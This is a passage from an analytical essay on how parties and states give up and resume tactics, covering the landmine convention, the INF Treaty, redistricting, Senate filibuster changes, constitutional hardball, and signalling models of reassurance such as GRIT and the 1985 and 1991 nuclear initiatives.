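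None of the five countries had a stockpile ready. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned for production to begin in 2026, so even on schedule the full lag would be at least most of a year and probably longer. It would have been worse, but anti-personnel mines are simple compared with nuclear warheads, the convention had never banned anti-vehicle mines, and Poland still had a company that made them.

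The convention also has an unusual rule that a country at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war when it decided in 2025 that it no longer wanted to be bound, and it announced that it would suspend the convention instead of withdrawing. Several other members objected that the convention has no provision for suspension. A country that gives notice only after it is invaded therefore can't lawfully take the tactic back during the war, when it needs it most. This gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave early, even if they hoped never to lay a mine.

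Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty banned production and flight tests but allowed research. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2019, when it gave six months' notice in February and left on 2 August.

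On 18 August, 16 days later, it launched a cruise missile from the ground on an island off California that flew more than 500 kilometres. The Department of Defense could do this so quickly because it had begun research in 2017, within the treaty's limits, and already had a suitable missile, a version of the Tomahawk, which the navy had been launching from ships for decades.

The 16 days cover only the time to a prepared test, not to a usable weapon. The army first sent a battery of its new ground launchers abroad, to the Philippines, in April 2024, more than four and a half years after the treaty ended. If the American accusation was right, Russia had fielded its missile before the United States was free to test one. Research the treaty permitted had shortened the lag, but the United States still had to develop, build and deploy the launchers.

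When a contest has fixed dates, a delay in undoing a ban matters only if it runs past the next date. Virginia's referendum came 172 days after the legislature's first vote, and New York's will come about two years after the Texas map, but each state missed exactly one congressional election. Wars have no fixed dates, so every month an army goes without the banned weapon may matter.

| Type of ban | Case | Lag | Cost of restoring the tactic |
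|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Texas's map | 51 days | A contested special session, then lawsuits |
| **Constitutional: one legislative vote and a referendum** | California's commission | 75 days | $121.8 million raised by supporters |
| **Constitutional: two votes with an election between them, and a referendum** | Virginia's commission | 172 days to a referendum that the court voided; now 2028 at the earliest | Over $64 million, with no new map |
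| **Constitutional: votes by two elected legislatures, and a referendum** | New York's redistricting rules | About two years | Not yet known |
| **Treaty that allows research** | INF Treaty | 6 months' notice, 16 days to a test, over 4½ years to deployment abroad | Research before the exit, new launchers after it |
| **Treaty that bans development and requires members to destroy their stocks** | Mine ban convention | 9–11 months to leave, plus the time to produce | A new stock built from almost nothing |

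## Constitutional hardball: entrenched gains and broken norms

Many political norms are not backed by law, so a party can abandon one without repealing anything. It may be able to take back a tactic it gave up in a single afternoon, compared with 75 days for California's new map. A party that holds back can still suffer a permanent loss, because its rival may use the time to win a gain that it can keep. Retaliating also carries a permanent risk, since neither party may be able to restore a norm once both have broken it.

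### Lawful moves that break unwritten rules

The law professor Mark Tushnet named such tactics in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004). A move counts as constitutional hardball if lawyers can defend it under existing doctrine, perhaps only barely, but it conflicts with understandings that politicians had taken for granted. The stakes must also be very high, such as control of the national government. Tushnet noted that these understandings are hard to identify outside a crisis because they go without saying.

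The standard example is the Supreme Court seat that fell vacant in February 2016. President Obama nominated Merrick Garland in March, and the Senate's Republican majority refused to hold a hearing. The Senate has a long custom of considering nominees promptly but no clear legal duty to do so. The seat was still empty when President Trump took office more than eleven months after the vacancy arose, and he filled it with Neil Gorsuch.

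Fishkin and Pozen (2018) describe two forms of hardball in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*. In the first, a party strains an unwritten rule of government for partisan ends, as in the Garland case. In the second, it tries to change the accepted meaning of the Constitution in an unusually aggressive or self-entrenching way. Many liberals put the first lawsuits against Obama's health insurance law in the second group, and many conservatives put his programmes to defer deportations there. Tushnet thought hardball occurs when politicians see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. Fishkin and Pozen dropped that condition because they found hardball in ordinary times as well. They also don't assume that hardball is always wrong.

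A party facing hardball has to compare two possible permanent losses. Suppose that the rival's gain, if it becomes entrenched, will take E points from the party over the years, and that the norm is worth N points. Retaliation lowers the chance of entrenchment by e, and restraint raises the chance that the norm survives by m. Leaving aside what either choice brings immediately, the party should retaliate when

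eE > mN.

Even when E is large, early action has to secure something lasting, as in Powell's models of preventive war. If retaliation can't stop the rival from keeping its gain, e is zero.

### The filibuster on nominations

Senators can filibuster, or hold up a vote by refusing to end debate, and the Senate's written rule requires 60 of its 100 members to stop them. Minorities long filibustered nominees only rarely. According to a count that Fishkin and Pozen cite, senators filed motions to end debate on fewer than one judicial nominee a year in the 40 years before Obama took office, and on more than seven a year from 2009 to 2013.

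Democrats had already stepped up the tactic under President George W. Bush, when they blocked Miguel Estrada and several other nominees to the federal appeals courts. Republicans threatened to abolish it. In 2005, seven senators from each party agreed that the Democrats would filibuster judges only in extraordinary circumstances and the Republicans would leave the rule alone. The agreement broke down under Obama, and the majority has since changed the Senate's practice four times.

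| Date | Majority | Change | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2013** | Democratic | A simple majority can end debate on any nominee except one to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| **April 2017** | Republican | The same for the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| **April 2019** | Republican | At most 2 more hours of debate, instead of 30, on trial judges and most executive posts below the cabinet | 51–48 |
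| **September 2025** | Republican | One vote can confirm many executive nominees below the cabinet | 53–45 |

Senators call the method the nuclear option. The majority leader claims, contrary to the written rule, that a simple majority is enough. The presiding officer rejects the claim, and the majority then votes to overturn that ruling, which sets a new precedent without changing the text of the rule.

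Each majority blamed its rule change on the other party's earlier conduct. In 2013, Democrats said they were ending a Republican campaign to block Obama's nominees. Republicans accused them of a power grab, and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, warned that Democrats would regret it. In 2017, Democrats filibustered Gorsuch because he was taking the seat they thought belonged to Garland. Republicans then removed the 60-vote requirement, and Senator Orrin Hatch wrote that Democrats had spent thirty years poisoning the confirmation process.

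In 2019, McConnell complained that Democrats were forcing long debates on minor nominees, and he pointed out that in 2013 senators of both parties had accepted similar limits for two years. Democrats brought up Garland and the other Obama nominees whom Republicans had blocked. In 2025, Republicans said that Democrats were forcing full votes on even uncontroversial nominees, and they based their change partly on an earlier Democratic proposal. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, warned Republicans that they would regret it. Within a month, the Senate had confirmed 48 nominees in one vote and 107 in another.

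No later majority has restored what an earlier one removed. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2015 and 2016 and kept the change they had called a power grab. Democrats controlled it from 2021 until early 2025 and kept both Republican changes, which helped them confirm Ketanji Brown Jackson to the Supreme Court by 53 votes to 47. A majority that restored the 60-vote requirement would be the first bound by it and would have to trust the next majority not to remove it again in an afternoon.

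The filibuster on ordinary legislation has survived the loss of the filibuster on nominations. In January 2022, two Democrats joined all the Republicans to block an exception for voting rights, and in the autumn of 2025 Republican leaders resisted Trump's demand to abolish it. Senators of both parties expect to be in the minority again, when the filibuster will protect them. But they expected that in 2013 too, when the Senate ended the filibuster for most nominations, so foresight alone doesn't save a norm.

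If the Democrats had left the filibuster rule alone in 2013, they could still have changed it when they next had a majority, in 2021. But they would have given up the judges they confirmed in the meantime, including three on the appeals court in Washington, which reviews many federal regulations. It is less clear that restraint would have saved the norm. A New Republic headline from the time, which Fishkin and Pozen cite, read "Democrats Will Pay for Nuking the Filibuster. But They Would Have Paid, Anyway." If that is right, m was close to zero.

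### Judges who outlast the majority

Court appointments are a clear case of entrenchment, because federal judges may serve for life and removing one takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate. J. Harvie Wilkinson was 39 when President Reagan nominated him to an appeals court, and he was still hearing cases in 2025, more than 40 years later. Fishkin and Pozen counted appeals judges who were under 40 when nominated and found eight under Reagan, three under the elder Bush, two under the younger Bush, and none under Clinton or Obama. Both parties have chosen very young judges since then. A Trump appointee joined an appeals court at 36 in 2019, and a Biden appointee did so at the same age in 2023.

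The blockade of Garland affected both who got the seat and how long it would be out of the Democrats' reach. Garland was 63 when Obama nominated him and would have turned 80 after 16 years on the court. Gorsuch was 49 when he joined it and will have served for 30 years if he stays until he is 80. If a seat is worth 1 point a year and the yearly discount factor is 0.95, 30 years are worth 15.7 points today. A House seat, which the party must win again after two years, is worth 1.95 points on the same scale, so winning the court seat once takes about eight times as much from the other party.

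By 2017 the Democrats could do little about that loss. Republicans had 52 seats and could remove the filibuster with 51 votes, so filibustering Gorsuch had almost no chance of keeping him off the court. Some Democrats preferred to save the tactic for a later nominee, and four of them voted to end the debate. A Republican majority might have hesitated to change the rules for someone more controversial. But if it would have removed the filibuster the first time the tactic mattered, saving it would have gained Democrats nothing, and the choice they argued over so bitterly made little difference.

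In 2016, some commentators urged Obama to treat the Senate's silence as consent and install Garland, or to appoint him during a recess. Obama did neither. A recess appointment would have expired by the end of 2017, while the seat Republicans were holding open was for life. Retaliating this way would have broken another norm and put Garland on the court for only about a year.

One party's entrenched gains don't prevent the other from making its own. The three judges whom Democrats placed on the federal appeals court in Washington after the 2013 rule change were still there in 2025. But Trump, who needed only simple majorities, appointed 54 appeals judges in his first four years, nearly as many as the 55 Obama had appointed in eight. A party can match its rival's appointments when enough vacancies come up under its own president, which depends a good deal on luck.

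A majority can also dilute the other side's judges by adding new ones. Congress sets the number of Supreme Court justices by ordinary law and has kept it at nine since 1869. After Brett Kavanaugh joined the court in October 2018, Pozen (2018) observed that liberal commentators were considering "packing the court" to a degree unthinkable a few years before. The Republican gain is therefore technically reversible, but Democrats would have to break the norm on the court's size and probably end the filibuster on legislation to reverse it. A later Republican majority could then add justices of its own.

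### Whether one party plays harder

Each party blames the other for the fights over nominations. Fishkin and Pozen argue that Republicans have played constitutional hardball more often and more intensely than Democrats since the mid-1990s, most clearly in Congress. They don't claim to have measured the difference. Each example requires a judgement about what the norm was, and they admit that their own politics may make them quicker to notice hardball on the right.

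Their evidence is a long list of episodes and a comparison of which tactics each party adopted from the other. Republicans adopted several tactics that Democrats had used, such as brief sham sessions to stop the president from making recess appointments. Democrats had not adopted some Republican tactics, such as credibly threatening to let the government default on its debt, passing laws likely to reduce the other party's turnout, and dismissing a Senate parliamentarian of their own choosing over an unwelcome ruling.

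Some explanations concern incentives. Of 39 contested congressional primaries counted from 1996 to 2010, 27 were between Republicans. Tea Party challengers then unseated more than a dozen Republican incumbents by 2014. Republicans who compromised therefore had more to fear from their own side than Democrats did. Outside donors also pushed Republicans away from compromise. In a 2010 poll, most Republicans preferred politicians who stand firm, while a large majority of Democrats preferred those who compromise.

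Other explanations concern beliefs. A party that wants a smaller federal government has less to lose if Congress and the president fail to agree on spending and federal offices shut down. In the payoff table, such a party has a higher P, which makes it harder to deter. If P rises from 1 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the discount factor needed for a grim threat to deter it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The other side may look timid because retaliating hurts it more.

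Many Republicans also think that government departed from the true Constitution in the 1930s, so they feel little obligation to follow norms that developed after that. Pearlstein (2019), reviewing the essay for Jotwell, pointed out that people who believe this may not regard their conduct as hardball. They would say they were upholding a written rule against an unwritten one. A rival that sees every such move as a deliberate defection may be misjudging them, though the effect on the norm is the same.

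Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, accepts that Republicans increasingly play hardball but doubts that they play more of it than Democrats do. He notes that the analysts whom Fishkin and Pozen cite for a "rough consensus" are all progressive. He adds Democratic examples, such as the Obama administration's refusal to defend a law against same-sex marriage in court and its nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says circumvented Congress. He also argues that if Republicans were to blame for the shutdowns under Clinton and Obama, Democrats in Congress were to blame for the nine they were involved in under Reagan and the elder Bush.

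He also asks how anyone could weigh Estrada against Garland. Garland's case involved a higher court, but Estrada's came first and weakened the norm that might have protected Garland. This is a serious problem for any count of hardball, because an early, minor breach may do more damage than the larger one it makes possible.

His shutdown example is weaker. Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, checked the nine cases and found that none lasted more than three days. One happened by accident because of a clash with social events. The longer of the two shutdowns in 1995–96 lasted 21 days, and the Republican speaker, Newt Gingrich, had publicly welcomed the prospect.

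In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019), Fishkin and Pozen reply that Bernstein confuses reciprocity with symmetry. Two parties can each play hardball in response to the other while one plays it harder. Fishkin and Pozen suggest identifying that party from evidence such as the participants' own words and the earlier pattern of negotiations. In the shutdown of 2018–19, Trump had said he was "proud to shut down the government for border security", while Democrats were passing "clean" bills that would have reopened the government without new demands.

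The same test gives the opposite result for the shutdown that began in October 2025. Republicans offered a clean bill, and Senate Democrats refused it because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies that were about to expire. It lasted 43 days, the longest until then. House Democrats had also impeached Trump twice by 2021, although the 2018 essay had listed "Democrats have not impeached a president" as one of its contrasts between the parties. Fishkin and Pozen had predicted that Democrats might become more aggressive but would not keep pace with Republicans. The gap between the parties looks smaller than it did, and the redistricting fight also suggests this. Still, the 2025 shutdown ended when eight members of the Democratic caucus gave in without getting the extension, much as Democrats had given in after three days in January 2018.

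Shugerman thinks that calling all these tactics hardball hides the most important difference among them. In baseball, hardball is rough but fair play, and a beanball is a pitch thrown at the batter's head. He reserves *beanball* for tactics meant to keep opponents from taking part in democracy at all, such as voting restrictions aimed at particular groups and extreme gerrymandering. Fishkin and Pozen doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line and would treat beanball as a kind of hardball, but they accept his main point. They contrast ending the "blue slip" custom, which let senators block judicial nominees from their home states, with purging voter rolls by a careless method that mostly removes the other party's supporters.

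The difference matters for retaliation. When one majority ends the blue slip, the next majority can appoint judges without it too. A purge, however, helps the party in power stay there, so the other party may not get its turn. This kind of hardball therefore has the highest E, and a party has the most reason to act early against it. But answering with another purge would disenfranchise still more people. Lawsuits, registration drives and laws that protect voters are better forms of early action.

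### Whether retaliation deters hardball

Even if Republicans do play more hardball, Democrats shouldn't necessarily match them. Fishkin and Pozen set out two possibilities. Republicans may have kept defecting because Democrats responded too mildly, in which case harsher retaliation would bring them back to cooperation. Or retaliation may lead to escalation with no obvious end, because polarised voters punish neither side. The law professor Jack Balkin took the first view in 2010, when he advised Democrats to play hardball to get Republicans to negotiate. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argued in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that Democrats would help would-be authoritarians if they fought like Republicans.

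Fishkin and Pozen think the record lends some support to the escalation view, since hardball by both parties has increased over a generation. But this increase isn't very good evidence for one view over the other. Under the first view, Republican hardball would also have increased if Democrats had responded too mildly throughout. The Senate case is better evidence, because the Democrats' 2013 change was a forceful response to obstruction, and Republicans responded by extending it to Supreme Court nominations. But this is only one sequence, and Republicans might have made their change even if Democrats hadn't made theirs.

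### How a broken norm recovers

A few broken norms in American politics have been restored. George Washington retired after two terms as president, and his successors followed that custom until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. The Twenty-second Amendment restored the limit in 1951. Roosevelt had died by then, and the amendment exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. Restoring the limit was possible partly because nobody in office had to give up an advantage, whereas a Senate majority with nominees to confirm would have to.

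A party can restrain its own members without waiting for its rival to act. Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court failed because members of his own party turned against it. The Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20, although Democrats held about three quarters of the seats, and the defeat strengthened the norm against changing the court's size for partisan ends. In 2018, Democrats in New Jersey proposed a redistricting change that critics called a gerrymander, but backed down within days after leading Democrats and liberal advocacy groups attacked it. Fishkin and Pozen contrast this with Michigan and Wisconsin, where outgoing Republican legislators passed bills that same month to weaken newly elected Democratic governors and met little criticism from national Republican leaders.

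The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested the effect of punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). They used a four-player prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so each token contributed left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one player kept everything while the others contributed everything, that player earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

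Subjects played ten rounds like this. In another ten, they could pay to reduce another person's earnings after seeing what the others had contributed. Spending 2 tokens on someone cut that person's earnings for the round by 20%. Some groups played the punishment rounds first and others played them last. A selfish player would never punish in the last round, because punishing costs money and can't influence anything afterwards.

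Without punishment, contributions collapsed. In groups that stayed together, people contributed a little under 40% of their tokens on average, and by the tenth round about half gave nothing. With punishment, the average was about 85%, and more than four fifths gave everything in the last round. In groups that changed members every round, the average was a little under 20% without punishment and nearly 60% with it. When the groups that had started without punishment were given it in the eleventh round, contributions jumped at once, so a norm that everyone had seen collapse recovered as soon as people could enforce it.

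Politicians can rarely punish a rival for breaking a norm without breaking it themselves. Subjects in the laboratory could punish a free rider and go on contributing, but in the Senate and in redistricting, the usual way to punish a defection is to defect as well. The rival may then treat the punishment as a fresh breach. Primary voters, donors and colleagues who withdraw their support come closer to the laboratory case, because they can hurt the offender without copying the offence.

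The subjects also could not tell who had punished them or take revenge in a later round. When the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let subjects retaliate in an experiment published in 2008, many did, others became less willing to punish, and contributions were lower than with one-sided punishment. Finally, the experimenters in the original study enforced the rules, so no free rider could use his earnings to abolish the punishment stage, which is roughly what a party does when it entrenches itself. The original experiment is good evidence that distrust after a collapse needn't be permanent, but much weaker evidence that two rival parties can rebuild a norm by punishing each other.

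### Alexander's case against fighting dirty

The argument about norms also concerns honesty in public debate. In February 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to a critic he calls Andrew Cord in *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*. Alexander had attacked an article that used false statistics for a cause he partly shared. Cord said that people who care about winning should use whatever works, because the other side will, and that Alexander would rather lose than do this. In Cord's view, using a tactic has no effect on whether opponents use it.

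Cord's position is stronger than the tone of the quarrel suggests. In a contest between millions of people, one writer's honesty has almost no influence on what the other side does, so the repeated game gives that writer no reason to hold back. The people a cause is meant to help will suffer if it loses, and they never agreed to the restraint. Norms of polite debate may also favour those who lose little by waiting. If only one side is scrupulous, the other will win more often and then set the rules for everyone.

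Alexander argues that if the importance of a cause justifies lies, as Cord holds, it would also justify bombs, and Cord's opponents could make the same argument about him. Catholics and Protestants in Ireland killed each other for years, and both were better off once they agreed to stop. Alexander thinks norms that nobody enforces from above survive partly because people who cooperate seek each other out and shut out those who don't. He half-jokingly attributes the rest to "divine grace", meaning inherited customs that hold for reasons nobody fully understands. For example, politicians usually distort a real statistic instead of inventing one.

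On this view, a person who refuses to lie gains allies, because people who want honest discussion join a community that offers it. Alexander worries less about open enemies of that community than about members who claim to follow its rules but break them, which is why he attacked an article from his own side. He writes that punishing the occasional defector, in his case by exclusion, seems to be a large part of keeping a norm alive, so he isn't recommending unconditional cooperation.

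The payoff table shows how allies can change the result. Suppose a party faces one rival that always lies and ten partners who cooperate with it as long as it stays honest. Honesty loses the party 1 point a round against the rival (P − S), but lying loses it 2 points a round (R − P) for each partner who stops cooperating in response. Staying honest is therefore the better choice if each of the ten has more than a 5% chance of leaving over a lie, even if Cord's claim about the rival is completely true.

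This depends on the partners noticing the lie and minding it. New Jersey's Democrats had allies who minded. In Indiana, Republican primary voters punished restraint, but voters in Republican-leaning Missouri rejected their own party's map. Support for a norm therefore varies a good deal, even within one party and one election cycle.

Alexander's argument also depends on people being able to leave. He could spend his time with honest people and ignore the rest. A Senate minority can't form another Senate, and the majority's rules apply to it whether it cooperates or not, so the argument fits communities, professions and newspapers better than legislatures.

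He also overstates the historical record when he claims that every case in which both sides laid down their weapons brought spectacular gains to both. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. The Christmas truce of 1914, one of his own examples, ended within days in most places, and commanders on both sides worked to prevent another. Agreements like these need ways to detect cheating and to stop outsiders from breaking them up.

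Alexander has a stronger case in denying that honesty is disarmament. A party that has told the truth for years can still start lying, and its record may make people more likely to believe it, whereas a party caught lying can't regain trust at will. That makes honesty the easier choice to undo, so option value favours it while the party is still learning what its rival will do. The exception is a lie that decides something lasting, such as an election whose winner appoints judges for life, because the honest side could not win back the seats by lying later.

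## Restraint as a signal to the rival

Keeping the ability to resume a tactic makes restraint safer but less convincing. A rival that sees a party hold back can't tell whether the party wants peace or is waiting for a better moment, and a promise that could be quickly broken doesn't remove that doubt. Destroying the weapons would be much better evidence of peaceful intent, but it would leave the party defenceless if the rival's intentions are bad.

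In the earlier example, successful restraint gained the party 28.9 points, while failure lost it 3.7 points if the tactic was easy to resume and 10.7 if it was not. If easily reversed restraint has a 20% chance of success, restraint that is harder to reverse needs more than a 34% chance to be the better choice.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A *costly signal* is an act that shows good intentions because its drawbacks would deter a party with bad intentions. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds that leaders can use to make their statements credible. They can *tie their hands* with a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for breaking, or *sink costs* by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. Leaders who sink costs bear them whether or not they later back down, while those who tie their hands are punished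 only if they do.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. The idea of tied hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who offered it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten to go to war for its interests around the world (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

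Real acts often combine two kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but also improves a state's chance of winning a war. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

These theories are mostly about leaders who want to look willing to fight. A leader who wants to look peaceful can tie hands by signing a treaty, or sink costs by scrapping expensive missiles. But expense alone proves little about peaceful intentions, because a hostile state might gladly scrap old missiles if its rival then lowered its guard. The step has to be worse for a hostile state than for a peaceful one, and a hostile state especially values the chance to exploit the other side.

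### A step that only a trustworthy party would take

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) built a theory of reassurance on this difference. He found that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy parties are. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) describes a two-round version of his model with two types of player. A trustworthy player prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other, as in the stag hunt, while an untrustworthy player prefers to exploit, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows only its own type. In the table, mutual defection is worth zero.

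| Type of player | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Both defect | Cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. If they met only once, even a trustworthy player would defect, because defecting would be worth 1/3 on average and cooperating would be worth 0.

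A second round changes this. Suppose that trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones defect, and that a trustworthy player cooperates in the second round only if both players cooperated in the first. The next table gives each type's expected total payoff from the two rounds.

| Type of player | Cooperates in the first round | Defects in the first round |
|---|---|---|
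| **Trustworthy** | 1/3 × (2 + 2) − 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 1/3 × (1 + 2) − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 |

The trustworthy player should take the risk of cooperating in the first round. The untrustworthy player could do the same and exploit its partner in the second, but it does better by exploiting its partner immediately. Cooperation in the first round is therefore a reliable sign of good intentions.

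This works only if the first round's stakes are neither too low nor too high. In the example, both rounds have the same stakes. If the first round's stakes were less than two thirds of the second's, untrustworthy players would cooperate too, to exploit their partners later for a larger gain. If the first round's stakes were more than twice the second's, trustworthy players would not dare to cooperate. When trust is lower, the first round's stakes must be lower too. For these payoffs and a level of trust t below one half, they must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the second round. At 10% trust, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. Suitable stakes always exist in theory, but a government could hardly judge the stakes of a weapons decision that precisely.

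Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player a type and told both players how likely the other was to be trustworthy (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. Players earned money from both rounds, plus 50 cents if they correctly guessed their partner's type after the first.

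As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was a stronger sign of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of a player's type. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had intermediate stakes.

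Pairs with low initial trust reached mutual cooperation much less often than the model predicts, though. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one in three, they failed to do so 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. In Kydd's theory, low initial trust only means starting with a smaller step, but it remained a serious obstacle in the laboratory, so two deeply suspicious parties shouldn't expect a single well-chosen step to be enough.

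### Osgood's plan for a series of steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a series of steps for the United States to take in the Cold War. He called the plan *graduated reciprocation in tension reduction*, or GRIT.

1. The party publicly declares that it wants to reduce tension, and explains how both sides would benefit.
2. It announces each step before taking it and invites the rival to respond, without dictating how.
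3. It takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and lets the rival check that it has done so.
4. It continues for some time without a reply.
5. If the rival reciprocates, the party takes slightly riskier steps. If the rival attacks or exploits it, the party retaliates.

Throughout Osgood's process, the party keeps enough nuclear and conventional forces to retaliate. Its steps are small and varied, so that the rival can't do fatal damage by exploiting any one of them. The party has to repeat these steps to show that it is sincere, because a hostile party might make one minor concession to set up a later betrayal but would have to give up a lot to make a long series of them. But a rival can dismiss small steps as propaganda, particularly when the party keeps the weapons that the rival fears most.

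Experiments from the same decade support Osgood's insistence on keeping the means to retaliate. In *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965) had people send messages over a channel that only one player could use at a time. A player could force the other off the channel with electric shocks. The opponent was a simulated pacifist that insisted on its fair turn but never used the shocks. Most subjects kept dominating it, including some who hadn't planned to at first.

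In 1967 the psychologist Morton Deutsch and three colleagues compared several ways of responding to aggression. Subjects played a game against an accomplice of the experimenters, who followed a fixed strategy. Players could cooperate, attack or defend themselves. Subjects exploited an accomplice who answered attacks with kindness, and they fought one who counter-attacked. The two players did best jointly when the accomplice defended himself without hitting back and returned any cooperation. This strategy needs a good defence, which a country facing nuclear missiles doesn't have.

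Svenn Lindskold began testing GRIT itself in the 1970s, using repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a simulated opponent. Subjects cooperated more with an opponent that announced its cooperative moves and then made them than with one that played tit-for-tat without explanation. Competitive players also cooperated more. These results offer some support for announcing each step, but the subjects had very little to lose, and their opponent had no weapons programme that might have made them doubt its word.

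### Nineteen months without an answer

Mikhail Gorbachev tried something close to GRIT soon after he became the Soviet leader in March 1985. On 28 July he wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He announced this the next day. He extended the moratorium several times, to a total of 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

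Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the American refusal, one of which was timing. The United States had begun to modernise its nuclear forces in 1981 and was still developing new weapons, while the Soviet programme, which had started earlier, had slowed down. Some American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. If he was right, the moratorium was not a credible signal, because a hostile Soviet government would have been just as willing to declare it.

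Another reason was distrust. Hardly anyone in the Reagan administration knew Gorbachev, and officials remembered how the previous test moratorium had ended in 1961. According to Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, they were determined "never to be taken in again". A halt in testing is easy to reverse, and Gorbachev's had no arrangements for verification.

The announcement made matters worse. Matlock wrote that when the Soviet government expected no agreement, it typically published an offer as soon as it had delivered it. One official in Washington called this offer a "grandstand call". The Americans did much the same, hurrying to invite Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada and publicising the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

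The United States would probably have refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing even if it had fully trusted Gorbachev. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the country would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Some officials also thought the moratorium was meant to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield, which he had resolved not to trade away. In the terms of Kydd's model, the United States preferred to test whether or not the Soviet Union did. A more convincing signal can change a rival's beliefs, but it can do little to change that kind of preference.

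The moratorium had some effect. American and Soviet experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and the two countries monitored tests together in 1988. In 1990 they ratified two test treaties from the 1970s. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, thinks Soviet persistence began to reduce Western suspicion.

The Soviet Union also kept its ability to test. It ended its moratorium after an American test in February 1987 and resumed testing later that month. Because the moratorium was easy to reverse, it did no lasting damage when the United States failed to reciprocate, but the ease of reversal had also made it less convincing.

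### An answer in eight days

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use on or near the battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead in any case.

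Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and tactical missile warheads, took 503 long-range missiles off alert, and declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, answered the next day.

| | **Soviet moratorium, 1985** | **American initiatives, 1991** |
|---|---|---|
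| **Step** | A halt in testing, easy to reverse | Withdrawing and destroying weapons, much harder to reverse |
| **Modernisation** | American programme under way, Soviet one slowing | Both largely complete |
| **Relations** | Improving after the crisis of 1983, but still distrustful | Major arms treaty signed two months earlier, cooperation against Iraq |
| **Announcement** | A letter, made public the next day | A briefing and a telephone call, then television the same day |
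| **Answer** | None in 19 months | Matching cuts in eight days |

The announcement probably mattered less than the other differences. Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' notice, less than Reagan had received in 1985. But Bush added personal contact. An American diplomat explained the plan to Gorbachev, and Bush then telephoned to ask for his reaction. This contact was easier because the two leaders already knew each other well. Bidgood and Revill can't say whether the contact, the relationship behind it or the size of the cuts best explains why Gorbachev took the offer seriously.

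Timing is easier to connect with the result, because in 1991 both governments had their own reasons to cut nuclear weapons. A failed coup in August had left Bush's advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and Bush also wanted to reduce the large budget deficit. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and an official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Many senior Soviet officials nevertheless doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them.

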